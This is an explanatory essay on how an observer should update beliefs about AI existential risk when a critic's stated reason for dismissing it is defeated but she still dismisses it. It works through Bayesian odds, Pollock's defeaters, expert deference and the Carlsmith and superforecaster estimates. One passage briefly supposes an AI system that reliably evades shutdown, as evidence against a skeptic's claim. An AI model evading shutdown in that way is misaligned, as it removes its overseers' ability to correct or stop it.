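# How to update when a critic's dismissal of AI risk outlives the reasons given for it

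## The question and the concepts it needs

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers disagree about its size to a degree unusual even among forecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) cites estimates of 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. A dismissal is a public judgment that the risk is negligible or does not deserve attention now. Most people who need a view on the risk cannot settle the question alone, so they treat expert judgments as evidence. An observer here is a person in that position.

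Suppose a computer scientist says in 2015 that human-level AI is centuries off and that worrying about it is therefore a waste of time. (Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Fortune (2016) reported.) Over the next ten years, AI systems do one thing after another that she had expected to take generations, and she cuts her forecast to about fifteen years. When a journalist then asks her about the risk again, she still calls it negligible.

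Later evidence contradicts the critic's reason, which makes it a defeated reason, but she still dismisses the risk. What should an observer believe about the risk, and how much weight should he give to what she says next?

Three explanations fit her record. She may have had other grounds all along that she didn't give (unstated grounds). She may have started from a low probability that didn't come from any argument, so her conclusion never depended on the talk of centuries (a prior before argument). Or facts that emerged after 2015 may support the old conclusion in a new way (new evidence). An observer would revise differently for each explanation, and more than one can apply to a real critic.

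### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before a particular piece of evidence comes in. Odds express a probability as a ratio, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) is a racehorse: at odds of 7 to 5 on winning, it has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. The likelihood ratio measures the force of a piece of evidence. It is the number of times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

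new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) starts from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. The odds that a given patient is sick are 1:4, a probability of 20 percent. A test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives new odds of 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100 people, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 people who test positive are sick.

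A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation. A ratio below 1 lowers them. For example, 10 percent of sick people and 70 percent of healthy people get a negative result on the same test, a ratio of 1/7. A negative result therefore lowers the odds of being sick from 1:4 to 1:28, a probability of a little over 3 percent.

The conclusion depends as much on the starting odds as on the test. If the patient comes from a population with one sick person for every 400 healthy ones, the same positive result gives odds of 3 to 400, which is still under 1 percent. Two doctors who start from different odds can therefore agree about what the test shows, disagree about whether the patient is sick, and both be reasoning correctly. The same can happen to two people who read the same news about AI.

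Like a test result, a critic's dismissal of a risk is evidence that the risk is small to the extent that critics like her are more likely to dismiss it when it is small than when it is large.

### How a reason fails

Most everyday reasons can lose their force when we learn more. Philosophers call the information that does this a defeater, and the standard classification of defeaters comes from John Pollock.

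Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* begins with someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Then he sees a black one in Australia. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion itself. His premises are still true, since the swans he saw earlier were white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, told him that not all swans are white, that would be a weaker rebutting defeater. Herbert could be wrong, but his saying so is some reason to think the conclusion false.

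Now Simon, who is reliable, remarks that Herbert is incompetent. His remark is a reason to stop treating Herbert's word as evidence, but it is not a reason to think that all swans are white. Pollock calls this kind of information an undercutting defeater. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) gives another example, an object that looks red under a red lamp. Anyone who knows about the lamp should stop relying on how the object looks, but has no reason to think it is some other color, because red objects look red in red light too.

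A reason can also fail by being false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives evidence that a reason is false its own name, a reason-defeating defeater, because it rebuts a premise instead of attacking the conclusion or the link between the two. "Human-level AI is centuries away" fails this way if human-level AI turns out to be close.

We can use the medical test example to quantify the differences. After testing positive, the patient has a 43 percent chance of having the disease, and the doctor then learns one more fact.

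| What the doctor learns | Kind of defeat | New odds of sickness | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory swapped two tubes, and the positive result belongs to someone else | false premise | 1:4 | 20% |
| The kit turns positive for 90% of healthy people as well | undercutting | 1:4 | 20% |
| The kit turns positive for 60% of healthy people, not 30% | partial undercutting | 3:8 | 27% |
| A separate test, negative for 10% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, comes back negative | rebutting | 3:32 | 9% |

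The swapped tube and the useless kit both return the patient's probability to 20 percent, where it was before anyone tested her. Only the separate test lowers it below that. By the same logic, an observer who lowered his estimate of AI existential risk because of the critic's argument in 2015, and who now sees that the argument fails, should return to his earlier estimate. To go higher, he needs evidence for the risk itself.

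Defeat can also be reversed. Once Simon has discredited Herbert, the belief that all swans are white is justified again, provided that Herbert's testimony was the only evidence against it. Something similar would happen to a critic's reason if an AI system appeared to pass a test that the critic had thought beyond it, and someone then found the answers in the system's training data. An observer therefore has to check the evidence against a critic's reason before counting that reason as defeated.

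### When an example falls and the claim stands

Critics often support a general claim with an example. Someone might say that current methods will never produce general intelligence, and add that the systems cannot even multiply two long numbers. If a system multiplies them a year later, the general claim is only partially defeated. It loses some of its support but not all, since the critic never said that multiplication was the only obstacle.

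The generalization that all swans are white loses only one supporting instance if a bird in the sample turns out to have been a goose, but it is refuted if one turns out to have been a black swan.

When a machine does something a critic said machines could not do, how much support her view loses depends on why she chose that example. If it was one of many similar failures, the others still support her view. If she chose it as the hardest obstacle, or as the achievement that would change her mind, she has lost most of her case. After machines have succeeded at six of her examples in a row, her next one deserves less weight even if no machine has succeeded at it yet, because her record undercuts trust in her judgment about what machines cannot do.

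Pollock had long held that defeat was all or nothing, so a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion did not weaken it at all. In the 2001 paper he changed his mind and argued that such defeaters act as "diminishers", which lower the justification of a belief without removing it. He still refused to treat the strength of an argument as a probability. For example, an engineer designing a bridge will readily use a hundred independent measurements together when each is 99 percent likely to be right, even though the chance that all hundred are right is only 37 percent.

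The disagreement matters in practice when a critic has several arguments and one fails. Pollock held that two separate arguments support a conclusion only as well as the stronger one does, so losing the weaker one does not weaken the support. Under the odds rule, the effects of independent arguments multiply. If each of two such arguments alone would cut an observer's odds on catastrophe to a third, together they cut them to a ninth. If one then fails, the odds triple, to a third of where they began. Pollock objects to adding reasons up because they may not be independent. In a community where people confirm each other's stories only when the stories are invented, for example, a second witness makes a story less credible. This is a good reason not to simply count arguments, but Pollock's engineer is deciding whether to accept a conclusion outright, while an observer who asks how probable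 a catastrophe is needs probabilities.

### What a failed argument leaves standing

A man who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is the country's largest city has a true belief but a bad reason for it. Refuting his reason doesn't make the belief false. Pollock states the general rule that a conclusion is undefeated as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. It is therefore a fallacy to reject a conclusion because somebody's argument for it failed, whether the conclusion is "AI poses no existential risk" or the opposite.

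The rule helps a critic less than it may seem to, because it requires that some undefeated argument exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Johnny, a boy who believes that he will turn into a zombie as soon as he dies. On reflection he can find no reason for the belief, and he sees that it is the kind of belief that needs one. This makes the belief unreasonable, even without evidence against zombies. Whether a dismissal of AI existential risk is like Johnny's belief is disputed. A critic can say that anyone should start by assigning a low probability to a prediction of human extinction, and that the people who predict it must give the reasons. Her opponent can answer that calling the risk "negligible" is a claim about probability and needs support like any other.

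Calling a critic biased does not refute her conclusion either. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that many AI researchers and executives have a conflict of interest because their careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development. If he is right about a particular critic, and she would call the risk negligible whether or not it was, then her saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1. An observer should ignore it rather than conclude that the risk is large. An incompetent critic can still be right by accident, and a well-paid one can be right on the merits. The observer should count her dismissal as evidence that the risk is real only if he thinks she is more likely to dismiss the risk when it is real than when it is not.

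Bias also matters only for what the observer has to take on trust. If he can check an argument himself, he can ignore the salary of the person who offered it.

Both sides face the charge of ulterior motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the same debate, briefly reject in a footnote the idea that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They also write that they cannot in good faith say whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive. This is the right policy, but it is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they promised to reveal the critics' motivations.

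### Three conclusions in one dismissal

"AI is nothing to worry about" can mean that human-level AI is far off, that advanced AI would be safe whenever it arrived, or that action now is unwarranted. People often conflate these claims, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Someone who expects human-level AI in two hundred years may still expect it to be lethal. Yampolskiy notes that skeptics who think superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is impossible typically agree that it could do harm if it existed. Someone else may expect human-level AI in five years and think it will be an obedient tool. A person who accepts the early date and the danger may still believe that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, gave a reason for this last belief when he compared designing safety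 mechanisms for an AI that nobody yet understands to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

"It is too far off" is a reason against acting now only if preparation will take less time than remains, and it gives no support to the claim that advanced AI would be harmless. Yampolskiy disputes the premise about preparation time, arguing that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI they are for.

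When the critic in the opening example cuts her forecast from centuries to fifteen years, the effect on her dismissal depends on what she meant by it. If she meant that action now was unwarranted, the new forecast removes her reason. It may also rebut her conclusion, because if preparation could easily take fifteen years, a fifteen-year forecast is a reason to begin now. If she meant that advanced AI would be harmless, the new forecast does not affect her claim, because the old one was never a reason for it.

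Different evidence would defeat other reasons. Littman's airbag argument can still hold if human-level AI is expected sooner, as long as nobody knows what the dangerous systems would look like. It would fail if current systems turned out to be similar enough to the dangerous ones to experiment on. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make roughly this reply, pointing out that AI is already in use in the world. The claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine is only about danger, so a system that reliably evaded shutdown would refute it without changing anyone's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

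Published surveys list many reasons for dismissing AI risk. Yampolskiy names about thirty-five objections and sorts them into six groups, covering priorities (it is too far off, something else matters more), technical matters (superintelligence is impossible, AI is only a tool), safety research (nobody can do it today), ethics (a superintelligence would be benevolent), bias (most AI researchers are not worried) and miscellaneous objections. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy regroup the objections by type of mistaken thinking, which assumes that the skeptics are mistaken, and Yampolskiy himself puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. Both surveys are useful catalogues of what skeptics say but poor guides to how good their reasons are. Field drew on Yampolskiy's categories for a questionnaire that 111 AI experts answered, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Of these, 42 percent agreed that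 artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about; 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated; and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

Yet 77 percent of Field's respondents also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent (42 + 77 − 100) believed both that general AI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned. These views are compatible, since a catastrophe might come from a less capable system. Field also found that agreement with "too far away" correlated strongly with other beliefs in the survey. This could be because people had a general attitude toward AI before they had any of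 the particular reasons, or because people tend to learn the reasons together.

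## What a dismissal is worth before and after its reason fails

In 2015 the critic in the opening example said publicly that the risk was not worth worrying about because human-level AI was centuries off. An observer who cannot assess that reason still learns something from her verdict. If he can assess it, he learns less from the verdict than he might expect, and once the reason fails he has to reassess how much weight to give her opinion.

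### Why an expert's verdict is evidence

A handwriting expert tells a court that her findings are a thousand times more probable if the defendant wrote a letter than if a stranger did. Lund and Iyer (2022) argue in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that a juror would misuse Bayes' rule by multiplying his own odds by a thousand, as many forensic textbooks imply he should, because the thousand is the expert's likelihood ratio and he needs his own. He should ask how likely she was to make that statement if the defendant wrote the letter, and how likely if someone else did. If he knows little about what she tends to say in cases where the answer is known, even her strongest opinion should move him only slightly.

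A simpler rule is to adopt an expert's probability when you learn it. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, describes this rule as popular but notes that the usual Bayesian model of it has problems when the person deferring is not an ideal reasoner. The rule has a more basic problem on AI existential risk, because nobody can adopt both Yampolskiy's 99 percent and LeCun's near zero.

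So the observer is in the juror's position. Suppose he thinks that a critic like ours would call the risk negligible with probability 0.9 if it is not serious and 0.6 if it is. Her verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the risk not being serious. If he initially gave a serious risk a probability of 50 percent, he should lower it to 40 percent, not adopt her probability. Lund and Iyer want forensic experts to publish how their methods perform on cases with known answers, so that jurors can base such numbers on data. There are no known answers about human extinction, so the 0.9 and 0.6 are guesses.

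### When the observer can inspect the reason

Yudkowsky illustrates his claim that "argument screens off authority" with a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving an argument. A listener can reasonably believe the geologist and doubt the boy. The listener then asks both for the full technical case, and the two cases turn out equally good, with references that check out. The geologist's fame is now worth almost nothing, because it mattered only as a sign that good arguments existed, and the listener now has the arguments.

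Screening off means that once we know one fact, a second fact adds no further information about the claim. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90 percent of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and hearing that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. On the same picture, the truth of a claim affects an expert's opinion only through the evidence and arguments that reach her:

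P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

The rule holds only if the listener can follow the argument and the argument contains everything that convinced the expert. Yudkowsky accepts that neither condition is fully met in practice, because a good expert is more likely to know about any counterevidence and judging an informal step can take decades of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself, although he has caught Jaynes in an algebra mistake.

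If "centuries off" was our critic's whole case, and the observer could check it, then her verdict in 2015 added no evidence beyond that argument, and none remains once the argument fails. Her continued dismissal is informative because it casts doubt on whether that was her whole case. Either her belief never depended on that reason, or something has since replaced it. The observer again has her verdict without the reasons behind it, as with the geologist's claim before anyone asked for the argument.

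In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), the philosopher Brian Weatherson considers the same question from the point of view of the person who made the judgment. A generally rational woman looks at some evidence and concludes that a claim is true. The fact that a rational person reached this conclusion also seems to support the claim, but counting it alongside the evidence looks like double counting, since she reached it only because of the evidence. One solution is to say that her judgment replaces, or "screens", the evidence. Weatherson traces several prominent views about disagreement to this principle and argues that it is false.

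Weatherson's main objection is a regress. If a person's judgment replaces her evidence, she must judge again, based on the fact that she has judged. The new judgment replaces the old one, and this continues until she has no evidence left. A defender could reply that rational people make only judgments that they would still endorse after learning that they had made them. Weatherson answers with the example of a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. The fan should move his forecast toward 50 percent, and then he should adjust the new forecast the same way. The only forecasts that he wouldn't have to adjust are 0, 50 and 100 percent. But he knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win, so the right forecast is between 50 and 100 percent.

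Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, went further and defended the converse principle, that the reasons behind a judgment screen off the judgment. This principle is close to Yudkowsky's position, and it implies that people who disagree should pool their evidence and ask what it supports instead of averaging their verdicts.

Weatherson and Yudkowsky still differ over people who have grounds to doubt their own reasoning. Suppose two friends, who have been right equally often in the past, split a $70 restaurant bill and add a 20 percent tip. One gets $42 each and the other gets $45. Weatherson thinks the first friend can stay confident, because half of 70 is 35 and a fifth of 35 is 7, which makes 42. In general, he thinks someone whose judgment follows the evidence should keep it even if she has evidence that she judges badly. Yudkowsky's rule applies only to listeners who have understood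 the argument, and even then he lets the expert keep some authority.

Yudkowsky's caution is the better guide for an observer of the AI debate. Weatherson's permission helps the observer only if he has read the arguments correctly, and he can't check his reading the way the diner can check a sum. He should therefore give some weight to what experts conclude, even after reading their reasons.

### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

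Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then employed by the funder Open Philanthropy, had written a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He broke the argument into six premises and estimated about a 5 percent chance that all six hold by 2070. Open Philanthropy later paid the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, review the report and give their own estimates. Their aggregate estimate in May 2023 was 1 percent.

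| Premise | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

(Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to 5 percent. The superforecasters' multiply to only 0.2 percent, because the aggregates of separate answers need not multiply to the aggregate of everyone's totals.)

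Carlsmith moved only a little toward the forecasters' view, and gave three reasons. He had read the arguments they had written so far and found little in them to change his mind. He did not know how far to defer to their numbers alone, since their record on very long-term questions is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does.

The first reason relies on screening off. The reviews gave Carlsmith the forecasters' arguments, so their numbers should add little, provided that the reviews contain most of what led to those numbers. They may not, because a forecaster with a good record may have a sense of how often alarming chains of events break down but be unable to put it in a review. Carlsmith's second reason addresses this, since it concerns how much he trusts the part they could not write down. The weakness of the first reason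 is that Carlsmith was judging criticism of his own report. He would have found the criticism unpersuasive if it was weak, but also if he was overrating his own case.

The third reason helps prevent double counting. If his 5 percent was already lower because of the doubters, then he learns something new from another group of doubters only where they surprise him, such as in how low their estimates are.

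The Equal Weight View, by comparison, would have taken Carlsmith to 3 percent. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) defines it as moving halfway toward an equally competent person who disagrees. But moving halfway ignores where the other person started. If the superforecasters had started at 0.1 percent and evidence unknown to Carlsmith had raised them to 1 percent, that evidence would have multiplied their odds by about ten. If Carlsmith trusted how they had weighed it, and it was independent of his own evidence, he should have multiplied his odds by ten too, which would have raised him to about 35 percent. If they had started at 10 percent, he should have gone down. You can't tell from a final probability which of these happened, which is one reason to ask a critic what she believed before she heard any arguments.

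The table is more useful than the total because it shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, including the one about timelines. Their lower total comes from the last three: that failures would be severe, that they would go on to disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Evidence that advanced AI is coming sooner than people thought would not reduce those doubts.

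### Losing the reason and hearing that she persists

When a critic's reason fails and she still dismisses the risk, the observer has two pieces of evidence that support opposite conclusions.

Suppose he was at 50 percent before he heard of her, and her 2015 argument halved his odds to 1:2, or 33 percent. When the argument fails, he goes back to 50 percent, like the doctor who learned about the swapped tubes. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) includes a similar step in its model of a criminal trial. When new facts discredit a source, the judge or jury stops believing the parts of each side's argument that depend on it.

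He should consider the interview in which she still calls the risk negligible only after that. With the numbers in the next part, the interview lowers his estimate from 50 to 43 percent. It is consistent for him to end up less worried than he was just before the interview but more worried than he was in 2015.

The observer should replace the critic's 2015 verdict with her current one. A common mistake is to keep the old verdict and add the new one, which counts one person's opinion twice. That would take the observer from 33 percent down to 27 percent, so the critic's continued confidence would have made him less worried than he was when her argument still looked sound. Similarly, a weather forecaster who says on Monday that Saturday will be dry, and says it again on Friday, has not given two independent forecasts. Friday's forecast takes account of whatever was behind Monday's, so Monday's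 adds no further information once Friday's is known.

The evidence that defeated the critic's reason may also bear directly on the risk. If fast progress leaves less time for safety work, that could raise the observer's estimate above 50 percent. He should count this once, as evidence about AI, and not again as a penalty on her verdict.

### The three explanations in numbers

Every number in this example is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often each kind of critic persists. The example is meant to show how the parts fit together.

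The observer starts at 50:50 on whether the risk is serious, setting aside the critic's earlier testimony. He doesn't know which of the three explanations fits her, so he gives each a probability. He gives 0.3 to unstated grounds, which have some connection to the truth, so she would be more likely to keep dismissing the risk if it is not serious. He gives 0.4 to a prior before argument, in which case she will almost certainly keep dismissing the risk whether or not it is serious. He gives the remaining 0.3 to her following new evidence. In that case she has given up her old reason and will dismiss the risk only if later facts support doing so, which is more likely if the risk is not serious but still far from certain.

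| Kind of critic | Weight | Chance she still dismisses if the risk is not serious | Chance she still dismisses if it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated grounds | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prior before argument | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Follows new evidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The chance of persistence under each hypothesis is a weighted average:

not serious: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.71

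serious: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53

The likelihood ratio is 0.71/0.53, or about 1.34 in favor of the dismissal, so the observer's probability that the risk is serious falls from 50 percent to 43 percent. If she had reversed herself instead, the ratio would have been 0.47/0.29, or about 1.62 in favor of the risk being serious, and his probability would have risen to 62 percent.

He can also learn about her from her persistence. Neil and colleagues raise or lower the weight of each side's model of a case according to how well it predicted the facts, and then average over the models. He can reweight the three explanations of her dismissal in the same way. Averaged over both hypotheses, a critic with unstated grounds persists with probability 0.6, one with a prior before argument with probability 0.95, and one who follows new evidence with probability 0.2. Multiplying these by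 the starting weights and rescaling raises the weight on a prior before argument from 0.40 to about 0.61. The weight on unstated grounds barely changes, at 0.29, and the weight on following new evidence falls to 0.10. Her persistence therefore most favors the explanation under which it is no evidence about the risk.

This limits how much we can learn from repeated persistence. Suppose a second reason of hers fails, she still dismisses the risk, and each kind of critic persists with the same chances as before. The chance of the whole record is 0.58 if the risk is not serious and 0.412 if it is, a ratio of 1.41. The second round multiplies the odds that the risk is not serious by only 1.05, because each time she persists after a reason fails, it becomes more likely that she would have dismissed the risk no matter what.

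Neil and colleagues point out that law differs from science because lawyers build their stories to fit facts they already know. Fitting those facts therefore supports a story less than predicting new ones would. Similarly, an observer who chooses his probabilities after reading the interview can make any explanation fit, so he should write them down beforehand.

### Checking the calculation and changing the weights

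Before he reads the interview, the observer expects the critic to persist with probability 0.62, the average of 0.71 and 0.53, and to reverse herself with probability 0.38. His expected estimate afterward is

0.62 × 42.7% + 0.38 × 61.8% = 50%

which is where he started. This is conservation of expected evidence: the average of the estimates someone might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the current one. If it came out at 45 percent, he should already be at 45 percent.

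People often break this rule. A person worried about AI might say that a critic's change of mind would be strong evidence of danger, but that her refusal to change it means nothing because she is stubborn. These claims are inconsistent, because if she is equally likely to persist whether or not the risk is serious, she is also equally likely to reverse herself, and then a reversal means nothing either. He can still say that persistence is *weak* evidence. In the example it is the more likely outcome, so it shifts his estimate by 7 percentage points, while a reversal would shift it by 12. A skeptic makes the same mistake if he treats every convert to his side as proof but dismisses everyone who stays worried as a crank.

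The starting weights are the softest part of the example, so we should see what happens when they change.

| Unstated grounds | Prior before argument | Follows new evidence | Ratio for the dismissal if she persists | Risk serious, if she persists | Risk serious, if she reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 43% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 48% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 38% | 67% |
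| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.61 | 38% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 31% | 63% |

The effect of her persistence depends mostly on the weight given to a prior before argument. At a weight of 0.8, her persistence barely changes the odds on the dismissal, and at zero it more than doubles them. How the observer divides the remaining weight between the other two explanations hardly changes the effect of persistence, as the third and fourth rows show, but it does change the effect of a reversal. Whatever the weights, the persistence ratio stays between 1 and 3, where 3 is the ratio for a critic who certainly follows new evidence (0.3/0.1).

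The result also depends on how closely her unstated grounds track the truth. If a critic with unstated grounds would persist with probability 0.7 when the risk is serious, instead of 0.4, the ratio under the original weights drops from 1.34 to 1.15. An observer who wants to put a lot of weight on her persistence therefore needs reason to think both that she has unstated grounds and that they are good.

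The starting estimate matters too, as it did with the medical test. With the original numbers, someone who starts at 10 percent instead of 50 percent ends at just under 8 percent if the critic persists and at 15 percent if the critic reverses herself.

### Marking a critic down for disagreeing

An observer who already thinks the risk is serious may dismiss the critic's opinion too quickly, reasoning that she is wrong about the risk and therefore unreliable.

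Someone who thinks AI risk is serious is partly justified in trusting a critic's judgment less because she dismisses it. Suppose he is 80 percent confident that the risk is serious, and thinks the critic is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a useless one, whose verdict is a coin toss. When she dismisses the risk, the chance that she is a good judge should fall from 50 percent to 34 percent, because a good judge would probably have agreed with him. But her verdict is also evidence about the risk. She had a 30 percent chance of dismissing it if it is serious and a 70 percent chance if it is not, so his confidence that it is serious should fall from 80 percent to 63 percent.

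He makes a mistake if he first lowers his estimate of her reliability because she disagrees with him, and then uses that lower estimate to weigh her verdict. This counts the same disagreement twice, once against her and once, with reduced weight, as evidence about AI, and it leaves him at 70 percent. If he disregards her judgment completely, he stays at 80 percent, and he can do the same with the next two critics. Three such critics should have brought him down to 24 percent if their judgments were independent.

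Weatherson discusses a stricter rule proposed by the philosopher Adam Elga. When an advisor disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through. The rule doesn't let you trust her judgment any less on the basis of the disputed question. Weatherson thinks this goes too far, because someone who can see that another person is misreading the evidence has learned something about that person. He has a point about the restaurant case, but few people can see a mistake about AI existential risk as clearly as a mistake in a $70 bill.

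In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) model what happens when trust in a source and belief in what it reports reinforce each other. Their learner knows about a subject only from testimony. He gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that his source is trustworthy and 0.4 to a rival hypothesis, and what he hears has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. After one update, his trust is 0.86. Two more reports raise it to 0.96 and then 0.99, even if they only repeat what the source has already said, because he multiplies his odds by four each time, as if each repetition were an independent observation. A learner who recognized the repeats would have stayed at 0.86.

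As the learner's trust in his favored source rises, his trust in any source that conflicts with it falls toward zero, and he stops learning from those sources. This is worse if the favored source is "argumentatively complete", meaning it always answers objections and always attacks the credibility of whoever raised them. Asher and Hunter prove that, under their assumptions, nobody has a sure way to argue such a learner out of his position, even if he is rational. Their proof is about an idealized learner, and their examples from American news media and conspiracy websites are anecdotes, so their work doesn't establish how often real people end up this way.

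Both sides of the AI debate offer reasons to discount their opponents. A worried observer can find writers who say that each new skeptic is paid by the industry or has not read the arguments, and a skeptical observer can find writers who say that each new convert has joined a doomsday movement. Anyone who accepts these explanations without checking them will soon discount every opponent's views.

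The proof's weak point is its assumption that the learner accepts a new view about whom to trust only when he has no argument against it, because his source will always give him one. Asher and Hunter propose discounting a source's attacks on its rivals. In their example, a learner who does this early enough keeps a weight of 0.4 on the rival source instead of letting it drop to zero, so he keeps learning from both.

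An observer can also judge people by their record on settled questions. *the emergent basis of expert trust* describes simulated communities built on a large set of real people's probability judgments. Their members gradually learned to give more weight to peers who outperformed them, without anyone labeling the experts, and they learned faster when they shared reputations. Our critic has since abandoned her forecast of centuries, and an observer can count that miss against her judgment of AI progress, whatever he thinks about the risk.

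## Grounds the critic has not stated

The most charitable explanation is that our critic lost one argument and had others. It has four premises:

1. In 2015 she had several grounds for calling the risk negligible.
2. She stated the one that was easiest to say.
3. Later evidence defeated that ground and left the others standing.
4. The others are good enough to support the dismissal without it.

The first two premises are easy to believe of almost any expert. A critic quoted in a newspaper has room to say that human-level AI is centuries off, but not to describe twenty years of watching ambitious systems fail in dull ways. The third premise needs more care, because grounds can share an assumption. If she also believed that society would have generations to adapt to each advance, that belief depended on her forecast and failed with it, even if she never mentioned it.

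The fourth premise matters most to the observer, and he can't check it while the grounds stay unstated. In the worked example, a critic of this kind had an 80 percent chance of persisting if the risk is not serious and a 40 percent chance if it is. Those figures assume that her grounds are fairly good. If her grounds had no connection to the truth, and she persisted 80 percent of the time either way, her persistence would lower the observer's estimate from 50 percent to 48 percent instead of 43 percent.

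### The objection people give and the one they have

In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people who reject his claims about superintelligence and, when asked why, point out that he has no PhD. He doubts that this is their true reason, since they don't raise it when he writes about human rationality. He expects that if he got the degree, they would tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. A person's true reason, as he uses the term, is whatever was decisive when she first rejected the idea, which need not be the best reason she could offer or the one she finds when she looks for a justification.

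Yudkowsky's main example is Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. People told Drexler to supply technical details or get a PhD. He spent six years doing both, and Yudkowsky never heard of any critic changing their mind as a result. In a longer version of the essay, Yudkowsky adds that his own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met one such demand after another and that little changed.

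These are anecdotes from an interested party, and readers of the essay offered other explanations. One commented that chemists ignored Drexler's book because it did not address the questions they would ask, such as how to synthesize the structures. If so, the critics who asked for technical details got the wrong ones, and their objection still stood. Another reader defended the demand for a PhD. He wrote that doctoral students in science build detailed models and watch nine out of ten fail, and that people who have been through this are less willing to extrapolate. On his account, "you have no PhD" is clumsy shorthand for a real objection that a diploma would not answer.

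Yudkowsky suspects that when two careful people still disagree after the first exchange, the real sources of their disagreement are hard to communicate or hard to expose. Otherwise they would have settled the matter already. Of the nine sources he lists, five are respectable:

- well-supported science or mathematics that few people know
- a long series of steps between what the listener already accepts and the conclusion
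- intuitions that come from picturing something specific and are hard to put into words
- the outlook of a profession, which may have good reason for it
- patterns that a person has learned to recognize from experience

The remaining four grounds are habit, emotional commitment to an outcome, fear that someone will expose a past mistake, and self-deception for pride or gain. Yudkowsky suggests that we may openly ask another person whether her view comes from an intuition or a professional outlook, but should leave her to examine the embarrassing possibilities herself. This is sound advice for an observer too, since he can see her record but not her motives.

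The essay's first commenter objected that a critic need not have one true objection, because many factors can combine into an estimate. This view fits probabilities better. A critic who loses one of several independent grounds can still reasonably call the risk small, but she should be less confident than before unless that ground never contributed to her estimate.

### Having a reason and believing for it

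A man knows that a bridge passed its last inspection, but he believes it is safe because he has driven over it every day for years. If the inspection report turns out to be a forgery, he loses a good reason for his belief but remains just as confident. Philosophers would say that he *had* the inspection as a reason but did not *base* his belief on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines the basing relation as one that holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief.

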